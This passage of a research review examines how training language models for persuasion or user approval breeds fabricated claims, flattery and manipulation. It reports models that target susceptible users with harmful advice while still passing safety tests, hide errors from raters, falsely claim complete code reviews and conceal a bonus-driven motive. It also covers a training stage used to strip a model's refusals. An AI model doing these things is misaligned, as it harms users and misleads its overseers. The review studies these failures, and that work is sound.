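GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Of these claims, 81 per cent scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated the claims in 198 messages, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's. All these messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain that the ratings are as good for other models' claims.

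The share of accurate claims usually fell when persuasion rose.

| Change | Effect on opinion change (pp) | Effect on share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama 405B to make facts up, instead of only to use facts | −0.73, not significant | −2.5 |

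The prompt that asked for facts and evidence also made the models much less accurate. Under it, 62 per cent of the claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, the figures were 56 and 70 per cent.

False claims could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a by-product of it. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute's own account of the study, cautiously suggests that a model trying to include more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material. There is some support for this in the data, because once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims, a higher number of false ones was not associated with more persuasion. The researchers also tested the question directly by telling Llama to make facts up, but this is weak evidence because it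 raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 pp, too little to show much about the effect of lying. The explanation makes little difference to users, who are exposed to the false claims in either case.

The researchers also estimated what combining every technique could achieve. They used a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of language model, prompt, training and personal data, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinions by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation, and by 26.1 pp among people who had disagreed at first. Each prediction came from a model fitted to other conversations, so selecting the highest predictions should not inflate these figures much. People may find it hard to match such effects, as AI models moved opinions more than professional canvassers did in *AI out-persuades expert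 humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

The 500 conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conversations. A participant in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore saw roughly seven inaccurate claims, while a participant in an average conversation saw about one.

### Training the writer on past successes

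Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained the model that writes the messages. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that somebody had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused when told to be more persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which ended the refusals. Next they fine-tuned it on a public collection of claims and supporting arguments from the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments for the same claim.

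Only this last stage made use of changes in people's opinions. Anthropic's data include readers' ratings of each claim before and after they read an argument. Dalmiere and colleagues treated the argument with the larger change as the winner and the other as the loser, and kept only pairs in which the two changes differed by more than 2 points. They trained on these pairs with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with the loss

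(log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2τ))²

Unlike DPO, IPO sets a target for the gap between the two logarithms. If τ is 0.5, one of the values the researchers tried, the target is 1. The loss is then lowest when the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is e (about 2.7) times what it was before, and it rises if the ratio grows further.

The researchers tested the models on 835 US adults, each assigned to read neutral texts, texts by GPT-4 or texts by the model from one of the three stages. Participants read a text on each of ten issues, such as whether to abolish the penny, and marked their position before and after. All but the neutral texts took the reader's background and values into account. The average change in position was 0.056 for neutral texts, 0.103 for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.178 after fine-tuning on arguments and 0.185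 after preference optimisation.

Fine-tuning increased the change by 0.075 (p = 0.006), while preference optimisation added 0.007, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −0.05 to +0.06, so the experiment can't rule out that preference optimisation helped almost as much as fine-tuning did. Preference optimisation had little room to improve the model, because the pairs came from the same collection the model had already been trained on. The researchers also chose the training settings by having another language model judge whether the texts were coherent, and did not check at that stage whether the texts persuaded anyone.

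This result differs from the *Science* study's, where fine-tuning did nothing and learning from people's responses worked, perhaps because the two studies fine-tuned very different models. Hackenburg and colleagues used models that could already argue in conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues started with one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so ordinary arguments could improve it more. In the second study, GPT-4 with instructions to persuade did no better than neutral text (0.055 against 0.056), which is hard to reconcile with the 6.1 pp effect of a GPT-4o message in the *Science* study. A supplementary analysis puts GPT-4 about 0.13 ahead of neutral text for a reader with typical initial views, but the plain averages don't show this advantage. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance, which they call an oversight.

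Social media provide far more data than surveys, but they do not measure opinion. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues at Adobe (2025) collected tweets by companies and paired those that the same account had posted within 45 days, that meant much the same, and that differed by at least 40 percentiles in likes. This produced about 1.57 million pairs. They then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to predict likes, to write tweets for a given number of likes, and to turn the less-liked tweet of a pair into the more-liked one. They also had the original model explain why one tweet got more likes than another, and adding these explanations to the training data improved the results further.

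The trained model picked the more successful of two tweets about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for random guessing. Human experts may do no better than chance. Singh and colleagues examined more than 1,000 advertisements by a large company and found no significant correlation between the budget marketers gave an ad and how well it did.

The evidence that the model can write persuasively is weaker, because a second model judged its tweets rather than an audience. The second model ranked the first somewhat above GPT-4o, but the researchers had trained it on all the data, including the test set, so both models had learned from the same likes. If a tweet in the data did well because of the time it was posted or the day's news, both could have learned to favour its wording, as in the "Happy Monday!" experiment.

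### Reinforcement learning with simulated listeners

Researchers in this area first used policy gradients with listeners that were themselves language models. Cheng and You trained a small persuader on such a listener, taking their approach from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender influences a rational receiver purely by deciding what information to reveal. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposed flood barriers are worth their cost, and that residents support a barrier only if they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to be worth its cost. If they hear nothing, they support none, and if the council reveals everything, they support 30. But the council can announce that it will issue favourable reports on all 30 good barriers and on 30 of the 70 bad ones. A barrier with a favourable report then has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being worth its cost, so the residents support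 60 barriers, even though they know the rule and reason correctly.

Cheng and You trained a persuader model to write arguments for a claim. The listener, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, stated its position on a scale from 1 to 7, and the persuader's reward depended on that position. They describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion, but the training reward has no term for truth. They trained one version with PPO and one with GRPO, on about 2,700 examples. Over three rounds of argument, the untrained model moved the listener by 0.21 points on average, and both trained versions moved it by 0.38. With only one round, none of them moved it by more than 0.03.

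These figures depend heavily on the listener. When Cheng and You replaced Llama with a Mistral model as the listener, the untrained persuader's effect in a single round rose from −0.01 to 1.21 points. Training produced much smaller gains, the largest averaging 0.33 points. Since two language models can differ this much in how easily they change their answers, neither is a reliable guide to how far a person would move.

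More recent work has produced larger shifts in simulated listeners, but also more fabricated claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models, rewarding them only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. On one set of test cases, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six within 100 training steps. The models invented facts more often when they had trained with a stubborn listener than with a neutral one. This decline in honesty is much steeper than the one selection caused in the *Science* study, though the audiences and counting methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

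A simulated listener also makes it easier to tell which messages were persuasive. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that measures the listener's belief after every turn, using the probabilities the listener model assigns to possible answers. The persuader then receives a separate reward for each message. The nearest equivalent with people is to interrupt the conversation after each reply to ask what they believe, which would be tedious and could itself affect their opinions.

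### Who changed their mind, and which model changed

No published study appears to have used a policy gradient to train a model on how its own messages changed real people's opinions. Two studies come closest, in different respects. Dalmiere and colleagues used preference pairs that reflect real changes of opinion, but the model being trained did not write the arguments, and the training was offline. Hackenburg and colleagues had their models write the messages, used people's opinions as data, and tested the result on new participants. This completed the charity's five steps once, but they did not retrain the reward model on the later conversations.

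The team could have used a policy gradient method with little extra difficulty, since it had a reward model and was already fine-tuning two open models. It could have used PPO to train one of these to write the next reply in a recorded conversation, with the predicted effect as the reward, without any new participants. Training on whole conversations would have required a way to generate the participant's replies. The reward model might have served, since it had also been trained to predict participants' next messages. It is unclear whether PPO would have worked better than selection, given the risk of overoptimisation.

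| Study and method | Audience | Outcome | Change to the writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, selection | People | Opinion before and after a conversation | None; a reward model chose among its drafts |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, imitation | People | Opinion before and after a conversation | Fine-tuning on conversations that preceded large shifts |
| Dalmiere and colleagues, fine-tuning | People | Position before and after reading | Fine-tuning on arguments, without using readers' responses |
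| Dalmiere and colleagues, preference optimisation | People | Position before and after reading | IPO on pairs ranked by readers' change of opinion |
| Singh and colleagues | Mainly a judge model | Predicted success in likes | Fine-tuning on pairs of tweets |
| Cheng and You | Simulated listeners | Stance on a seven-point scale | PPO or GRPO |
| *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* | Simulated listeners | Shift in belief | Reinforcement learning |
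| *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* | Simulated listeners | Shift in belief at each turn | Online reinforcement learning |

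## How optimising for approval produces false claims, flattery and manipulation

Several models in these studies became less accurate as they became more persuasive, although nobody rewarded them for errors. This is probably because the reward depends only on how the audience responds. Suppose the charity's assistant sometimes tells visitors that a water company spilled sewage 120 times last year, which is true, and sometimes says 1,200 times. Unless some visitors know the real number and react badly to the false one, nothing in the training data shows that the second claim is false.

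Training then favours whichever figure wins more signatures. Suppose the model starts by using the false figure in 10 per cent of its appeals, and training uses a KL penalty with β = 0.1. If both figures earn the same reward, the share stays at about 10 per cent, so accuracy depends on the model's initial habits and on chance. If visitors prefer the false figure by just 55 to 45, the share rises to 45 per cent. If they prefer the true one by the same margin, it falls to 1.5 per cent.

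Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If a share p of the model's original texts contain a certain feature, such as a false claim, training changes that share by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the texts with the feature, m₀ is the same average over the texts without it, and Z is the average over all texts. If the model never invents figures before training, p is zero and training cannot increase it.

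The exponential also gives great weight to the few texts with the highest scores. Suppose that 99 per cent of the appeals with a false figure score 0.2 below the truthful ones, but 1 per cent are so striking that they score 1 above the truthful ones. Mild training, with β = 1, lowers the share of false appeals from 10 to 8.5 per cent. Stronger training, with β = 0.1, raises it to 96 per cent. A developer who checked the model only after mild training would see fewer false appeals and could wrongly expect stronger training to reduce them further.

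### What people's choices reward

Some evidence on flattery comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which examined people's choices between chatbot replies in three public datasets. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply endorsed it. In Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote on pairs of replies, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points among crowdworkers in an Anthropic dataset and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

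Much of this agreement was deserved, because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable reply. In Community Alignment, it was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable one. Training on Chatbot Arena would therefore reward a model for endorsing such claims, while training on Community Alignment would slightly discourage it from doing so.

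Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since that person may share the misconception. The contrast between the two datasets fits this idea, although they also differ in subjects and instructions. If the conjecture is right, hearts and similar reactions are a particularly risky reward, because they always come from the person the model is talking to. In 2025, OpenAI partly blamed short-term user feedback for an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o.

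However, reward models often score truthful replies higher than false ones. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n selection made the model agree with the mistake more often as n increased, while on the rest it made the model more truthful.

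Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from those that had only learned to predict text to the finished models. Even the earliest versions shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. When a user merely objected to an answer, the early versions largely kept it, while every later version gave it up more often. Some of those later versions had been trained to imitate example answers but never on preferences, so training on approval cannot fully explain this habit either.

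### Competing for customers, voters and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real US candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

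The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the messages that most characters preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the characters' comments. Neither version used PPO. To measure the gains, the researchers compared the trained and original models head-to-head on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct.

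El and Zou summarise their results as a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3 per cent increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3 per cent of the contests. The increases in misconduct are relative to the starting rates, which were low. The sales and election figures also combine different training runs. For example, the 4.9 per cent gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism reported with it come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that run.

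The following table keeps each gain with its own model, using the text feedback version throughout.

| Task and model | Contests won by trained model | Type of misconduct | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Deceptive marketing | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
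| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Llama's 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from about 23 pitches to 27, could easily be due to chance. Qwen's rise in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be explained by chance. Llama's posts, however, contained less disinformation after training.

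"Disinformation" here means any number that was not in the source text, so it includes true figures the model happened to know and excludes false claims without numbers. One post that did meet the definition put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, at 80, where the news article said at least 78. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

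All the prompts told the models to stay true to the description, the biography or the facts. Misconduct still rose in most cases, probably because the instruction did not affect the reward. The audience saw only the two messages, so it could not tell whether the watch case was silicone. El and Zou did not train any models without the instruction, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have behaved.

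False claims were not the main reason the models won more often. The share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive rose by 0.3 percentage points, while its share of contests won rose by 5.9. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a loss into a win, deception would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, it would explain at most two-fifths. The models seem to have learned to write more vividly, which sometimes involved inventing details.

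When the researchers replaced the characters with profiles that listed only age, sex, education, income and type of area, deceptive marketing and populism again rose for both models. Disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. How these behaviours change therefore depends on the audience as well as the training.

In one test with real people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its result with the simulated customers. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal carries over to what people say they would buy. But very few of the model's pitches were deceptive, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether people reward deception. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish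 invented claims.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeated the cycle of writing, rating and training many times, with language models as the users. The study trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs of responses. In each round, the model held new conversations and the simulated users rated them from 1 to 10. The model was then trained on the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

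In the conversations, users asked for support with a bad habit such as gambling, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or views on politics. The booking software always failed, but the users couldn't see this. The model had gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds of training for approval, it was encouraging the bad habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

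The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward some of this behaviour, so it isn't surprising that it scored well. The more important result comes from an experiment in which only some users rewarded the model for encouraging their habits, while the others preferred honest advice. Even when the susceptible users were just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

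Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group is enough. Say a harmful reply earns 1 point more than good advice from a susceptible user and 1 point less from anyone else. Giving the harmful reply to everybody would lower the model's average reward by 0.96, but giving it only to the susceptible 2 per cent would raise the average by 0.02. Because the policy assigns probabilities separately for each situation, the model can obtain this higher reward if something in the conversation reveals which users are susceptible.

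In the main experiment, notes about each user gave strong hints, such as that someone was gullible. But arbitrary hints also worked. When half the users were susceptible and the only sign of this was their favourite colour, the model learned to target those who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. In another version, all users started with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by their later replies. It behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of the susceptible users and 20 per cent of the others. With poorer information about users, the model targeted them less precisely, so some of the harm reached people who had not rewarded it.

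Commercial assistants often have such information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Conversations with a different person also raised it, so the models were not simply adapting to the individual.

### How the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even at 75 per cent of the total, these data did little to stop the model from encouraging bad habits. But they did improve its results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was.

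The tests also missed the selective behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the signs that triggered the harmful replies. Even a perfect test on a random sample of users would have shown only about a 2 percentage point increase in harmful replies.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Screening often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was best in every task. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. GPT-4o-mini apparently detected lies more easily than misplaced concern, so training favoured the behaviour that was harder to detect.

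When the researchers let the model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It is unclear whether this reasoning reflects what produced the advice, but a supervisor who relied on it would read a well-meaning explanation.

### Are simulated audiences too gullible?

Both experiments used language models to play people, and real people may be harder to fool. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this from customer service. It found that AI agents had higher success rates with most general-purpose simulated customers than with real people, up to 77.8 per cent compared with 63.6 per cent. The simulated customers volunteered the necessary information and stayed polite when things went wrong.

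Cooperative simulated users are not necessarily gullible, though. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated replies with what people had actually written at the same point in a conversation. When an assistant challenged the user's opinion, the amount of pushback changed far less in one GPT-based simulator than in real people. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to the human replies. The first simulator objected mainly when the assistant was factually wrong, and even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Simulated users like this would probably punish false statements about well-known facts more than people do, and reward flattery less, but they still could not check what a particular watch case is made of.

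Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of users who reward harmful behaviour, not a realistic average user. Such a minority plausibly exists, since people can like an answer because it confirms their views, because its harm comes later or because they can't see what the assistant did. But the minority must also give enough feedback for a model to learn from. The simulated users rated every conversation, whereas only about one in a thousand of Meta AI's replies received a heart. If 2 per cent of users gave hearts to harmful replies at that rate, a million replies would yield about 20 such hearts and a billion would yield about 20,000. The danger is therefore greater for a very large service than for a small one.

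Evidence from real people supports parts of the mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues also say that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. This suggests that the optimisation may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it caused those conversations. No published experiment appears to have trained a model repeatedly on real users' ratings and tested whether it learned to single out susceptible users.

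### When the truth does better

Optimisation favours truthful persuasion when a false claim loses more reward than it gains. Suppose 1,000 people look at the watch case. With an accurate description, 50 buy it, and the shop makes £10 on each sale. If the description falsely promises silicone, 60 buy it, but some notice the difference and return it, leaving the shop with a £15 loss on each of those sales. If more than one in fifteen buyers return the case, the shop earns less from the false description than from the accurate one. A model would still learn to write "silicone" unless its reward was calculated after the returns came in.

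A late reward works here because buyers can check the claim once they hold the product. Similarly, in the booking task, a traveller without a ticket finds out at the airport at the latest, and would then give a low rating for a lie that had earned a high one at the end of the chat. Repeated dealings help because customers have more chances to discover a false claim, and the shop can see that they have stopped buying even if they never complain. Competitors, journalists and reviewers can also warn people who would not have checked a claim themselves.

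Political claims are often harder to check. Someone who signs the charity's petition because of the false sewage figure may never learn the true one, and would then give the same answer in a survey a year later. Rewarding a model based on that later survey would reinforce whichever falsehoods last. Williams and colleagues mention earlier predictions that manipulation will get worse when systems optimise for distant outcomes. They tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to test this.

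Measuring later can also give a better metric that still doesn't measure whether users benefit. If Chai judged its reward models by how many users came back after a month instead of by conversation length, it would choose a different reward model. But the users who came back might include people whose bad habits the chatbot had encouraged.

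## How harmful actions can come to look beneficial to owners and the public

A model's owners, the people and organisations that build, deploy or make decisions about it, rarely watch it work. They judge it by customer ratings, summary figures and, increasingly, its own reports of what it has done. Training a model to win approval raises these measures, so owners can believe it is improving while its actions do more harm.

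### A plan with a hidden cost

Suppose a town council uses a model to propose flood defences, and the council's figures cover only the town. Plan H would save the town £6 million in flood damage, but its walls would send the water into a village downstream, causing £10 million of damage there. Plan S would save the town £3 million and harm nobody.

| Plan | Benefit in the council's figures (£ million) | Hidden cost (£ million) | True value (£ million) |
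|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| S | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The councillors give each plan one point per £1 million of benefit in the council's figures, and the model learns from their ratings. If it starts by proposing each plan half the time and trains with a KL penalty of β = 1, it ends up proposing H 95 per cent of the time. The average benefit in the council's figures rises from £4.5 million to £5.9 million, while the average true value falls from −£0.5 million to −£3.7 million.

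The ratings also affect how the model describes plan H. A report on H scores −4 if it mentions the village and 6 if it doesn't. This 10-point gap is more than three times the gap between the two plans, so the model has a stronger incentive to omit the village than to choose H.

General suspicion doesn't help the council. If the councillors assume that every plan has a hidden cost of £5 million, H's score falls to 1 and S's to −2, so H is still 3 points ahead. The councillors need information that lets them tell the plans apart. If an inspector discovers the village's losses with probability q, H's average score is 6 − 10q, which is lower than S's when q exceeds 0.3. But training then also rewards anything that makes inspection less effective. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise H's average score from 1 to 4, putting H ahead of S again.

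### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem in general terms. A rater sees only some of what the model did, forms a belief about the rest and judges the result by its expected value. Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value that the rater expects. Training on the rater's comparisons maximises the average of G_obs. The rater's mistakes are of two kinds:

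overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

For a council that takes its figures at face value, E⁺ is 10 for plan H and 0 for plan S.

Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the truly best policy. They call it deceptive inflation if the trained policy looks better to the rater and has a higher average E⁺. They call it overjustification if the trained policy has a lower average E⁻ but is truly worse, because it gives up too much to make a good impression. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor learns more about the work, but they have no time left to discuss the next steps.

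They prove that if training on such ratings misses the best policy, the result must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that the best policy is not also the one that looks best. The proof uses the fact that, averaged over everything a policy does, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its average G_obs − G must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

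In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log, from which the assistant can hide error messages. When the log contains no message about a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who is too suspicious of silence teaches the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

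Developers can correct for this if they know what raters believe about the things raters don't see. In four small simulated problems, ordinary training never found the best action, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices were consistent with several sets of values, so even unlimited feedback could not have shown which was right. But real developers don't know exactly what their raters assume. The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size, which has to be measured in experiments.

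### Models that report on their own work

Lang and colleagues leave out the complication of a system that reports its own results to its owners, though they mention an example, an AI asset manager that tells clients their investments are growing when they are shrinking. Coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks on their own, already report on their own work every day.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a payment service before its release. The agents could have read everything, but in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs they left at least one file unopened. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely reported that it had read every file, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the unopened files. Nobody had put the agents under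 pressure or asked them to deceive. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so an owner who relied on the reports would have been most reassured about some of the worst reviews.

False reports are also common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from recorded sessions with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. They also studied 339 claims from cases where the agent backed down after a user objected, and about 69 per cent of these claims overstated success. One agent reported that its repair ensured a database had the tables it needed, but the repair discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user discovered this only when the same errors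 came back.

Neither study shows that training on approval caused the false reports, but Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a reward had this effect. Developers trained a model to predict what software tools would return, and an AI judge scored its predictions. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores without making them more accurate.

An organisation's managers and owners may also want different things. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The chief executive's $250,000 bonus depended on reaching a profit target, and cutting the investment would raise profit now but lower it in later years. When the company was about to miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when it was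 on course. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but a follow-up test with four of the models gave a clearer result, with an increase of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive. Three of the eight models showed no significant increase when they reported to the chief executive. The eight also included older models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer ones may behave differently.

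In one trial, the model calculated in its private reasoning that ending a research programme would secure the bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main reason for doing so. In its explanation to the chief executive, it recommended ending the programme because of its lead chemist's departure and other business risks, and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that comparing the two texts does not establish why they differ. But a board member who read only the explanation would have had no reason to suspect a conflict of interest.

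### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that ordinary training on human ratings makes models better at misleading people. The researchers used PPO to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

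Training raised the share of outputs that people judged correct by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs. The share that was actually correct hardly changed. People accepted 65 or 70 per cent of wrong answers about the stories after training, compared with 41 or 47 per cent before. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The story model had learned to support its answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who check only a handful of examples could be fooled in the same way.

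In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on much of this. They found two problems that the original paper did not mention. The training software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which made 86 to 88 per cent of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model did not receive the stories at all, so it could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

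Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story set-ups with a newer model, and gave both that model and the reward model the full text. The share of correct answers rose from 49 to 72 per cent, as did the reward over the same training. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, in which the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either.

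The experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-run training, but it illustrates Lang and colleagues' theory well. Training improved only the appearance of correctness when the reward model was not given the facts, whereas telling the truth was the easiest way to earn a high score when it was. Many real raters fall between these two cases. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, had the whole story, but would have needed about fifteen minutes to read it at an ordinary speed.

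### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Favourable test results can lead a company to release a worse model, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory of users and its training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

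Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests on the model, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery, and none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the test results over the testers' impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

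The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

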